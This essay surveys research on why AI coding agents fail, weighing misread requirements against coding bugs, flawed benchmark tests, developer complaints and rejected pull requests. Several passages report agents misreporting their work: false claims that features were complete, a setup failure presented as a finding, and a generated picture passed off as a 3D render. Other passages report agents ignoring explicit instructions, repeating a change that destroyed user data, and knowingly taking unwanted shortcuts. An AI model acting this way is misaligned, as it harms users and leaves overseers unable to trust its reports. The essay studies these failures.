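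In more than half of these misreadings, however, the agent skipped one of about 55 listed requirements rather than misunderstanding it. A simple comparison of the finished program with the list would have shown what was missing. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to declare the work finished too early. A model that works longer and keeps a checklist could avoid many of these failures without understanding the requirements any better.

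#### A plan can pass on a misunderstanding

Zeng and colleagues also varied how the work was divided, keeping the model and tools the same. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single agent met 43.0 percent of the requirements. Splitting the work between a developer agent and a tester agent raised this to 53.5 percent. Adding a designer agent that first wrote a detailed design document lowered it to 32.8 percent.

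Their explanation is that the developer agent had both the design and the original requirements, but treated the design as authoritative and paid less attention to the requirements. Any mistake in the design then ended up in the program. They inferred this from the results and did not test it separately, but it is plausible that a scaffold could lead an agent to faithfully implement a wrong understanding in this way.

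This also affects the sample of 1,000 unmet requirements, which came from all three arrangements. The arrangement with the designer left the most requirements unmet, about 42 percent of the total. If the sample had the same proportions, about two fifths of it came from an arrangement that there is little reason to use, given these results.

### Do stronger models fail more on requirements?

The three studies agree that requirements are a leading cause of failure, but they counted different things.

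| Study | Models | What the researchers counted | Who assigned the cause | Requirement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unmet requirements in whole programs | A model, revised by people | 50% |
| Jiang and colleagues, May 2026 | Three leading models of 2025 | Failed attempts at real issues | Three researchers | 29%, or about 50% with partial fixes |
| Zhou and colleagues, August 2026 | Six models of 2026 | Failed runs on real issues | A model, checked on a sample | 42 to 60% |

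The table can't show a trend, because the tasks, scaffolds and definitions changed along with the models. The share appears to rise from the older models to the newer ones, starting from Jiang and colleagues' lower figure, but establishing a trend would require comparing weak and strong models under a single scheme. Zhou and colleagues say that five other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Compass, offer some analysis of where failures arise, but that none consistently assigns failures to requirements, planning and coding.

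The benchmark tested models of quite different strength. The best combination, Kimi K3 in OpenCode, solved 49.7 percent of the tasks, and the weakest, MiniMax-M3 in Codex, solved 17.8 percent. If the published ranges for each kind of failure cover all 18 combinations, requirement failures must make up between 49 and 74 percent of all failures for the best combination and between 30 and 56 percent for the weakest.

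This fits the idea that requirement failures become more prominent as agents improve, but does not establish it, because the two ranges overlap and the two models ran in different scaffolds. The difference in scaffolds could account for much of the gap, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share differed by 23 percentage points between scaffolds.

Jiang and colleagues' results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, with the scaffold held constant. Claude failed least often, in 70 of 300 attempts, and 32.9 percent of its failures were failures of understanding, compared with 27.7 percent for Gemini and GPT-5 together. Claude had almost as many failures of understanding per 100 attempts (7.7) as the other two (8.0), so nearly all of its advantage came from making fewer mistakes of other kinds.

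The evidence that failures of understanding make up a rising share as agents improve is suggestive at best. Claude's larger share is what one would expect if programming improves and understanding doesn't, but five fewer such failures would have brought it down to that of the others. With three attempts per task, two tasks could make that difference. The three models were also close in ability. *EvoCode-Bench* found the opposite pattern, with the weakest agents failing mostly by missing requirements.

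### Paid projects and office work

An agent succeeds on these benchmarks by passing tests or meeting a list of requirements, but a client paying for work may reject it for reasons that nobody wrote down.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, from architecture and video to data analysis and web apps. People compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

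These results show how many projects were accepted, not at which stage the others failed, but the published examples give some idea of what went wrong. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 made the change, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. The agent understood the brief but fell short in executing it, unless "as good as a jeweller would make it" counts as an implicit requirement.

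Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. The agent delivered an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator instead of from the 3D model. This may be a knowing deviation, if the agent knew what the client expected.

Agents also improved when a second agent, acting as a demanding client, checked their work against the brief and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found that the first agent was usually too optimistic about its own output. Since both agents worked from the same brief, the first agent must already have had the information it needed to avoid at least some of its failures.

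In the same tests, the researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators, but it was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3 percent. Catching the false bathroom picture, for instance, required opening the 3D file and looking at it. The judge in SWE-RPG has an easier job because it has an answer key and a written record to compare. Still, a judge that is accurate for one generation of agents may not be for the next, which matters for any study of how the causes of failure change over time.

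The research group Epoch AI tried agents on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria the group would apply to an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the successors of both, met the standard for employees.

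In the October tests, the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Nobody had written that charts should be simple, but the model could have inferred it from the samples, so this failure resembles a misread requirement.

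GPT-6 Astra's most striking mistake came in a pilot experiment on other models, where it set their output limit too low, so that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. The agent seems to have understood the assignment but made a setup error and failed to recognise it. That is much closer to an implementation bug than to a misread requirement, and it shows that the best models of late 2026 still make such bugs.

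Hong and colleagues also dropped basic chart-making from the task set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Such decisions are sensible, but they affect later failure counts. If benchmark designers remove clearly specified tasks as soon as agents master them, a growing share of the remaining failures will come from open-ended tasks, even if agents understand people no worse than before.

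## Do failed hidden tests prove that a requirement was misread?

A failed hidden test doesn't prove that the agent misread a requirement. The test may check a detail that wasn't in the request and that no user would care about. SWE-bench and similar benchmarks use tests from the change that the project's developers made, and the agent never sees those tests. The developers wrote them to confirm that their own change worked, so a different change that also works can fail them.

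### A working patch that failed

Jiang and colleagues describe a clear case from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's development server restarts itself when the code changes, and the request was for it to keep Python's `-X` options when it restarts. Gemini's patch listed the flag and its value as two items, such as `'-X', 'utf8'`, while the developers' patch joined them into one, `'-Xutf8'`. Python accepts both, and Gemini's patch passed the model's own test script. But it failed the hidden test, which compared the whole list with one that contained the joined form.

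The line just above the change already used the joined form for a similar option, `-W`, so an agent that copied that style would have passed. An agent could therefore have guessed the expected form, but that doesn't make it a requirement, because nobody who runs the server would notice the difference.

Jiang and colleagues counted 40 of the 243 failures (16.5 percent) as this general type, but some of the 40 are less clear-cut. In another Django task, the request reported a crash with a `TypeError`, and the hidden test also required the code to handle a `ValueError`. When the researchers tried the task again with a warning that issue descriptions may be incomplete and that hidden tests often check more than the descriptions mention, all the models handled both errors. As the paper describes it, the warning didn't name the second error, so the models were able to foresee it. A strict reviewer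 could therefore say that they had missed an implicit requirement the first time.

### Which unstated details could an agent have known?

An unstated detail matters if the requester would mind a different choice. In that case, it also matters whether the agent could have found out what they wanted.

An agent can work out some details from the repository, such as the need to leave CSV import alone in the OpenRefine example. If it misses one of these, it has misread the requirement.

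Other details can be settled only by asking the user. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task for the security scanner Vuls, which had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If it couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Two agents followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The person who wanted the list might well prefer one of these, and could easily have said which. This is a requirement defect rather than a misreading. A good agent might have asked which name to use, but these benchmarks usually don't provide anyone to ask.

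The remaining details are arbitrary choices by the original developers. One request asked Pylint to show type hints in its diagrams. The developers wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error. The person who wanted type hints would accept any function name, so the agent hasn't misread a requirement or made any other mistake.

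A hidden test can even contradict the request. In a task for OpenLibrary, the description called for one space and the test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a task in which the original developers had made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the tests from before the fix. An agent that reads such a request correctly will fail the hidden test for doing so.

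#### Unstated requirements in SWE-RPG

SWE-RPG doesn't separate these cases. Its list of unstated points came partly from the developers' fix, and an agent checked each point against the repository, that fix and a plan derived from it. A detail could therefore count as an implicit requirement because it matched the fix, even if the coding agent had no information that pointed to it.

Zhou and colleagues checked that the items didn't give away details of the implementation, which should have removed some arbitrary choices. But about 44 percent of the items concern interfaces, code structure and naming, or the meaning of data structures, where arbitrary choices are most likely. An agent could infer some of these choices from the project's conventions but would have no way to infer others. The estimated 42 to 60 percent of failures that SWE-RPG attributes to requirements is therefore best treated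 as an upper limit on the share caused by misreading.

### What the audits found

Several groups have checked how many benchmark tasks are faulty. OpenAI took 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review and repair SWE-bench Pro. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for overly strict tests in both benchmarks.

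| Audit | Tasks covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% faulty |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | All 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% faulty according to supervised agents, 34.1% according to engineers |
| Dan and colleagues, October 2026 | The same 731 | 66% repaired or removed |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All 500 and all 731 | Over-strict tests in 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro |

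The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited tasks, which were ones that o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, and that is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Most of the 82 had tests that enforced a particular implementation (49 tasks) or checked for functions that the description didn't mention (26).

The 66 percent overstates how often the tests conflict with the instructions or go beyond them. About half of the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed had faults in the grading software or its environment. Only 141 tasks, or 19 percent of the benchmark, had tests that required something the instructions never stated, and another 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests. OpenAI's totals for SWE-bench Pro also include tests that check too little, which let bad patches pass rather than rejecting good ones.

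Aggarwal and Hu's models had no access to the repositories, so they may have flagged details that the existing code would have settled. But they caught 89 percent of the tasks already known to have over-strict tests and wrongly flagged only 4 percent of those known to be sound. The researchers then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, 61 percent of which passed the looser tests.

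Loosening any test lets more patches pass, though. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but not a related one, which is what you would expect from an agent that missed an implicit requirement. So some of the 61 percent may be real failures.

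Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, ran a smaller audit comparing the graders' verdicts with those of a language model. It found that SWE-bench Pro's graders rejected 24 percent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Together, the audits suggest that graders can reject correct work on roughly a fifth of the tasks in these benchmarks, and perhaps a third in SWE-bench Pro.

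#### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests have the opposite effect of hiding real requirement failures. A task for the forum software NodeBB asked that invited users be able to register without an email address. According to *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, both tests supply an email address, so an agent that ignored the main point of the request could still pass.

*SWE-ABS* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening such tests, estimates that one in five accepted SWE-bench patches is wrong. Of the wrong patches it classifies, 29 percent fixed the main case but missed related ones. Studies that examine only failed runs exclude these patches. However, stricter tests can bring back the first problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were initially tied to the behaviour of the developers' own patch, so the researchers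 had to revise or remove them.

### Labelling by the earliest mistake

Zhou and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both label each failure by its earliest mistake, which favours misread requirements over later mistakes even when the tests are perfect. Suppose an agent misreads the requirement in 30 of 100 tasks and, independently, makes a programming mistake in 30. Both happen in 9 tasks, so 51 tasks fail. Labelling by the earliest mistake counts those 9 as requirement failures, so it attributes 30 failures (59 percent) to requirements and 21 (41 percent) to programming, although the two mistakes are equally common. Labelling by the last mistake would reverse the figures.

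Jiang and colleagues limit the effect by counting only mistakes that decided the outcome, whereas the judge in SWE-RPG looks for any departure from the answer key. Agents miss many of the unstated points, so there will often be an early departure to find, even if it did no harm. Checking how often successful runs miss the same points would show how many of these omissions are harmless.

This method does give a good reason to work on understanding first. A remedy would have to start with the earliest mistake, because flawless code doesn't help an agent that has set out to build the wrong thing, and some later mistakes follow from the misreading and would disappear with it. But the requirement share doesn't measure how many failures better understanding would prevent. In the example, perfect reading would fix only 21 of the 30 runs labelled as requirement failures, and perfect programming would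 also fix 21 runs. Giving the agent the missing information and running the task again, as Jiang and colleagues did for some of their tasks, tests the effect of better understanding more directly.

### Why faulty tasks matter more as agents improve

Better agents solve more of the sound tasks, but a task whose tests reject correct work can remain unsolved however good the agents become. Faulty tasks therefore make up a larger share of those still unsolved.

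Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and 50 of them have tests that reject correct work. Every agent fails those 50, and researchers label them all as requirement failures. On the other 950 tasks, requirement failures are always 20 percent of all failures.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 400 | 100 |
| Failures on faulty tasks | 50 | 50 |
| Failures on sound tasks | 350 | 50 |
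| Real requirement failures | 70 | 10 |
| Measured requirement share | 30% | 60% |

The measured share doubles, although the real share hasn't changed. A study comparing these two agents would seem to confirm that better agents fail mainly by misreading requirements.

In real benchmarks, too, faults are concentrated in the tasks that agents fail. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5 percent of those that nearly all of them solved. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found 15 faulty tasks in another benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, and says these faults would have been difficult to find before agents neared the top score.

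The effect of labelling each failure by its earliest mistake doesn't necessarily grow in this way. If misreadings and programming mistakes both fell to 3 in 100 tasks and remained independent, they would rarely coincide, and the share of failures attributed to misreading in the earlier example would drop from 59 to 51 percent. But the tasks that remain unsolved tend to be hard, and several things may go wrong at once in them, so the bias can persist or increase. Labelling by earliest mistake also makes faulty tasks more misleading. If a test requires an arbitrary detail, the agent may first depart from the developers' fix on that detail, and a judge who relies on the fix will record a missed requirement.

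But agents can pass faulty tasks. The best success rate on SWE-bench Verified, 97 percent, leaves only about 15 failures, so the agent that achieved it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty. It may have followed the project's conventions, guessed well, or seen the answers in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the request didn't explicitly call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Such recall can make a newer model seem better at reading requirements and lower its measured share of requirement failures.

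Correcting for faulty tests moves the results of the two main studies in opposite directions. Jiang and colleagues put the 40 failures caused by faulty tests in separate categories, so excluding them raises the share of failures in understanding from 29 to 35 percent. SWE-RPG has no such category. If 16.5 percent of its failures also came from over-strict tests, and the judge labelled them all as requirement failures, removing them would lower the share of requirement failures from 42–60 percent to about 31–52 percent. Requirements would still be a leading cause, but might not account for most failures.

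Repairing the tasks avoids the need for such corrections and makes the tasks fairer, but it also makes them a weaker test of whether agents can work out what a request leaves out. Dan and colleagues mostly added the missing details to the instructions. Of 27 instructions they repaired, 18 belonged to tasks that every agent had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. On the whole revised benchmark, the best agent failed only four of 642 tasks. But the engineers' rule was to state any new behaviour that a hidden test checks, even if a careful agent could have worked it out from the code.

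## What do developers correct when they work with agents?

Benchmarks use tests to decide whether an agent has failed, but in ordinary work the developer decides, and often explains the objection in the next message. In records of these conversations, developers complain more often about misread intent than about faulty code, and more often still about agents that break an explicit instruction. Complaints became rarer between early 2025 and spring 2026, but the share about misread intent did not clearly grow.

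### How the corrections were found

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. About 60 percent took place in a code editor with a built-in agent, such as Cursor, and the rest on the command line, mostly in Claude Code. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026 and come from developers who chose to publish their logs.

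The researchers counted a failure only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth message may make sense only given an instruction in the third. For each failure, the model wrote a short description and quoted the messages supporting it.

This first pass produced 29,896 candidates, many of them wrong. Sometimes the model flagged behaviour that hadn't bothered the developer. More often it drew a conclusion that the log couldn't support. For example, it concluded that the agent had never edited a file, when the log might not have recorded the edit. In a second pass, GPT-5.4 compared each description with its quotations and kept 16,118 episodes, or 54 percent.

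Two experts checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93 percent genuine. Annotators also looked for missed episodes in 30 sessions and gave the method an average score of 1.77 out of 2, where 2 meant it had found everything. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 sessions, they found 362 episodes, compared with 340 using GPT-5.4, with a similar mix of symptoms. The episodes therefore seem a fairly reliable record of what developers complained about.

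### What the developers objected to

GPT-5.4 then labelled the symptoms of each episode, using categories that two of the researchers had developed from samples. About 30 percent of episodes have more than one label, so the columns below add up to more than 100 percent.

| Symptom | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
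| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Gave a false report of its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote a faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the code or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

#### Misread intent

In 44.1 percent of the misread-intent episodes, the request left an important gap. One developer with a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more memes as the user moves down the page, and called it pagination. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. The agent's reading was possible, since both designs deliver a long list in portions, but the developer had apparently expected buttons or page numbers. A strict judge could call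 this a misreading because "paginate" usually suggests separate pages, though a more lenient one could blame the request.

Other requests were clear enough, but agents still misread them. A developer asked why one slide in a presentation was showing in landscape. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides to the squarer 4:3 format instead of explaining, when the developer wanted all of them in widescreen. In 39 percent of the episodes where an agent did more than the developer asked, it also misread the developer's intent.

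Multiplying the percentages shows that about 12 percent of all episodes involved both misread intent and an underspecified request, and 15 percent involved misread intent for some other or unknown reason. Agents could have filled some of the gaps in the underspecified requests from the code or the conversation, so misreadings of an adequate request probably account for between 15 and 27 percent of episodes, before counting any constraint violations.

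These figures are rough. When two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes, they agreed on the cause 65 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer 72 percent of the time. They agreed on the symptom 79 percent of the time, so the 27 percent figure for misread intent is more reliable than its breakdown by cause.

#### Violated constraints

Many of the constraints were about how the agents should work. Developers told agents to stop asking for confirmation, to reuse an existing to-do list, or to mark a task as done only after approval, but the agents didn't follow these instructions. One developer wanted a small database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a full migration.

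It can be hard to separate explicit constraints from implicit requirements. In one of the worst episodes, a developer asked for passwordless login, and the agent made a configuration change that recreated the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing users' data. After the developer complained, the agent made another change that would have deleted the store again. Tang and colleagues label this a violated constraint, but they write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible. The first change therefore broke an implicit requirement, and only the second ignored the developer's objection.

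Violated constraints count as misread requirements if the agent misunderstood them, and otherwise as knowing deviations. If all of them were misread requirements, they and misread intent would together account for 38 to 65 percent of episodes, depending on how much the two labels overlap.

#### Faulty code and false reports

Complaints about misread intent outnumber complaints about faulty implementation by about three to two, and by almost three to one on the command line. But some bugs may have been labeled as something else. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check that a feature was complete and working, and the agent answered that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database lacked the column for it.

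Tang and colleagues label that episode only as a false report, although the feature was also broken. They asked annotators to prefer a single label for the most central problem, and a developer who has just been told that everything works may well consider that false claim a bigger problem than the bug. The 17.8 percent for faulty implementation therefore probably understates how often bugs caused trouble.

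#### Misreading people and misreading code

Developers complained about misread intent more than twice as often as about a misdiagnosis of the code or the problem. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), a study of agents' written reasoning, found the opposite pattern. Agents were wrong in 5.5 percent of their claims about the task, 13.5 percent of their claims about existing code, and 14.7 percent of their predictions about code they had yet to write. Claims about the task had the lowest error rate for every model.

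Both results could be right. An agent that is wrong about the code may find out when a command or test fails, before the developer sees anything, but running the code rarely corrects a false belief about what the developer wants. Counting wrong claims also misses requirements that the agent never mentioned. Developers' messages may specify less than the tasks in that study.

### Did misread intent take over as agents improved?

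Tang and colleagues also tracked how the complaints changed from February 2025 to April 2026. They applied one labelling scheme to the same kinds of records throughout, which makes this the most direct test so far of whether requirement failures become more prominent over time.

The number of episodes per developer message fell steadily, by about 0.8 per 100 messages each month on a fitted line, or roughly 12 per 100 over the whole period. Part of this fall may reflect a shift to the command line, since the command-line logs are concentrated in the later months and average 5.1 episodes per 100 messages, compared with 13.2 in editors. But a complete switch from editors to the command line would explain a fall of only about 8 per 100, so agents probably did cause fewer complaints, if the two measures are comparable.

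The researchers then fitted a trend to each symptom's daily share of episodes, first for all sessions and then separately for the two settings.

| Symptom | All sessions | Editor only | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated constraint | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| False report | Rose | No significant change | No significant change |
| Misread intent | Fell | No significant change | No significant change |
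| Faulty implementation | Fell | Fell | No significant change |

The share of episodes involving faulty implementation fell, as one would expect if agents were getting better at programming. The share involving misread intent also fell. Since there were fewer episodes per message overall, complaints about misread intent became rarer per message too.

#### How the mix of sessions affects the shares

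The share of misread intent fell overall because more of the later episodes came from command-line sessions, where that share is lower. Within each setting, the estimated trend pointed slightly upward, though not significantly. The hypothetical figures below show how the overall share can fall without falling in either setting.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Misread intent in editor episodes | 28% | 29% |
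| Misread intent in command-line episodes | 24% | 25% |
| Episodes that come from editors | 90% | 20% |
| Misread intent in all episodes | 27.6% | 25.8% |

The share rises by a point in each setting but falls by almost two points overall. The same shift would affect the other symptoms much more. If the shares within each setting stayed at their averages, the shift would lower faulty implementation by about 10 points and raise violated constraints by about 12.

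The separate trends are therefore the better evidence. In editor sessions, faulty implementation became less common and violated constraints more common, while misread intent stayed about the same. On the command line, the only clear trend among these four is the rise in violated constraints. These trends count against the literal claim that better agents fail mainly by misreading. They don't settle the broader version, because some of the violated constraints may have been requirement failures. A small rise in misread intent could also have gone undetected.

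#### Time is a poor measure of ability

The researchers couldn't check whether better models were responsible for these trends. The logs for most sessions don't record which model the developer used, and in those that do, nearly all the responses came from Claude models. Developers may also have changed what they asked for, how they phrased it and what they bothered to complain about between 2025 and 2026. The data end in April 2026, so they leave out every model released since.

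A message is also an imperfect unit of work. Developers on the command line sent more messages per session, a median of five compared with three in editors. The published shares imply that about 65 percent of episodes came from editors, which is roughly 85 episodes per 100 editor sessions and 68 per 100 command-line sessions. The two settings are therefore much closer per session than per message.

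### How often developers push back

Some of these sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat, a growing public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. The September 2026 version of *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. It reports that Claude Code users pushed back after about 46 percent of prompts, or 50 percent counting the times they interrupted the agent while it was working.

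This is about nine times the rate that Tang and colleagues found on the command line, even though the two studies share some data. The main reason is probably that they counted different things. Baumann and colleagues count every message that resists or redirects the agent, including "actually, let's do X instead", which may mean only that the developer had a new idea. Tang and colleagues count each breakdown once, however many messages it takes to sort out, and only if it materially held up the developer's work.

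SWE-chat divides pushback into three kinds. In a failure report, the developer says something doesn't work. In a rejection, the developer refuses or undoes the work without offering a specific fix. In a correction, the developer supplies missing context, clears up a misunderstanding, points out an error or changes the requirements. Because corrections can follow from flawed requests, misreadings or changes of mind, even an exact count wouldn't show how often agents misread requirements.

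Developers seem to rarely change their minds about the overall goal. Such changes characterised only 4.6 percent of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the code, and 8 percent of the others. In the most common type of session, the developer had a stable goal and kept correcting how the agent carried it out. However, a language model classified the sessions, and it agreed with human experts on only 69 of 100.

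Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions that their model had rated least successful. In many, the developer stopped the agent before it delivered anything useful. In many others, the agent's work had nothing to do with the request. In one example, a developer asked for an update to a README file, which explains a project to its users, and the agent started running installation commands. The developer interrupted it and sent the same request again, word for word. The same words were apparently enough to explain what the developer wanted, so the agent seems to have misread an adequate request.

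The rate of pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although agents were improving. This may be because people gave them more to do. From February onward, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent.

Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce that found severe overselling of success in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues' figures imply around 18 false reports per 100 command-line sessions. If the two samples are similar, most false reports were less severe, such as declaring a fix finished without testing it properly.

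### Why maintainers reject agents' work

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers can merge or reject. Most of the recorded reasons for rejecting agents' pull requests have little to do with whether the agent understood the requirements.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 71 percent of them. The researchers then sampled 600 of the rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible.

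| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it | 228 |
| It duplicated other work | 142 |
| It failed automated tests or builds | 99 |
| Maintainers didn't want the feature | 24 |
| The implementation was incorrect | 19 |
| The implementation was incomplete | 15 |
| The agent didn't follow reviewers' instructions | 9 |
| The description showed a misunderstanding of the task | 7 |
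| Other | 19 |

Unwanted features, unfollowed instructions and misunderstood tasks make up 40 of the 562, or 7 percent. Even that overstates how often agents misread requirements. Ehsani and colleagues classed one maintainer's objection as an unwanted feature, but the maintainer mainly complained that the change was too big to review. An agent may also have built an unwanted feature exactly as somebody asked, in which case the disagreement is between that person and the maintainers.

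A fairer comparison leaves out pull requests that failed for other reasons, such as duplication or lack of review. The 40 are 23 percent of the remaining 173, which were rejected over either requirements or code. Also counting all 19 incorrect implementations, because that category includes code that solves the wrong problem, would raise the share to 34 percent.

Rejection records tend to show whichever problem maintainers notice first, which is often a failed test. Maintainers who see one have little reason to ask whether the agent understood the task. Benchmark studies in which researchers label the agent's earliest mistake are more likely to count misread requirements.

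*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only bug fixes from the same collection of pull requests. Another pull request had already solved the problem in 22.1 percent of the 326 rejected fixes sampled. Failed tests accounted for 18.1 percent of the rejections and incorrect or incomplete fixes for 15.3 percent. The paper has no category for misread requirements, so any misreadings are probably counted in those last two groups. The results also depend heavily on the agent, as 50 of the 59 rejections for failed tests involved OpenAI's Codex.

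Other researchers had similar difficulty identifying causes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributes 35.7 percent of 353 rejections to an observable failure by the agent and 31.2 percent to something else, and leaves 33.1 percent unexplained. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 14 reasons for rejecting bug fixes. In 23 cases, the agent's provider caused the problem, for example by limiting requests. Such records are weak evidence about how often agents misread requirements.

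### Mistakes that nobody corrects

All these records include only problems that somebody noticed and left a trace of. Developers often fix small bugs in their editor without telling the agent, but they are more likely to complain when it ignores an instruction. Tang and colleagues note that their data therefore capture violated constraints more completely than minor coding errors. This is another reason to think the reported share of faulty implementation is too low.

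Developers don't notice some mistakes. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools in tests that ended in November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The lab describes errors in business logic and in error handling as the most serious and common problems, but doesn't give the frequency of each pattern. Both kinds of error often go unnoticed because the program appears to run normally.

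Business logic means the rules that a program applies for its owner, such as prices and permissions. In DAPLab's example, a shop gives 10 percent off orders over $40. The agent might instead apply the discount only to individual items over $40. A customer who buys two $30 items would then pay $60 instead of $54. The program doesn't crash, and a developer who tests it with a single $50 item sees the correct price of $45.

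The agent may have misread "orders" as "items", or it may have understood the rule and put the calculation in the wrong place. DAPLab describes the pattern both as misunderstanding users' constraints and as failing to build them into the application correctly. Either mistake appears among developers' corrections only if someone checks the total.

Poor error handling can hide other failures. In a journal app, the agent built a button to summarize the day's entry. It used a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one, so the request to the outside service failed. The app then showed a stock sentence about having had a good day, which a user whose day had been good might mistake for a real summary.

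Security flaws are similar, since developers rarely state that code should be secure and can't see a flaw by using the program. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each change. Changes written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written entirely by people. Yet developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session.

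## Does the agent misunderstand, or does it know what was wanted?

Better agents will fail mainly by misreading requirements only if they are trying to do what people ask, and sometimes they aren't. In experiments since 2025, agents have recognised that a shortcut isn't what the user wants and taken it anyway, at rates that differ enormously between models. Developers' most common complaint is also that agents break explicit instructions, and the logs often don't show why.

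### Three explanations for the same patch

In the OpenRefine example, an agent that stopped trimming CSV files could have misread the request, or could have known that CSV had to stay the same and changed it anyway. It could also have understood this at first but lost track of it after a long search through the parser code. The patch would be identical in all three cases.

A lost requirement is harder to classify than a misreading or a knowing deviation. It is an implementation bug if we consider what the agent understood at the start, but a misreading if we consider what it understood when it made the edit, since the agent could have reread the request.

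Tang and colleagues tried to assign causes to the developer complaints they collected. They attributed only 4.3 percent of episodes to lost context, as when an agent deleted something the developer had earlier asked it to keep. They attributed 36.5 percent to not following an instruction the agent had clearly received, and could not determine the cause of 26.9 percent. The 36.5 percent is a residual category for clear instructions that the agent didn't follow, so it doesn't measure how often agents knowingly deviated. An instruction can be in the log and still have no influence on the agent 50 messages later, so the agent had probably lost the requirement in some of these episodes too.

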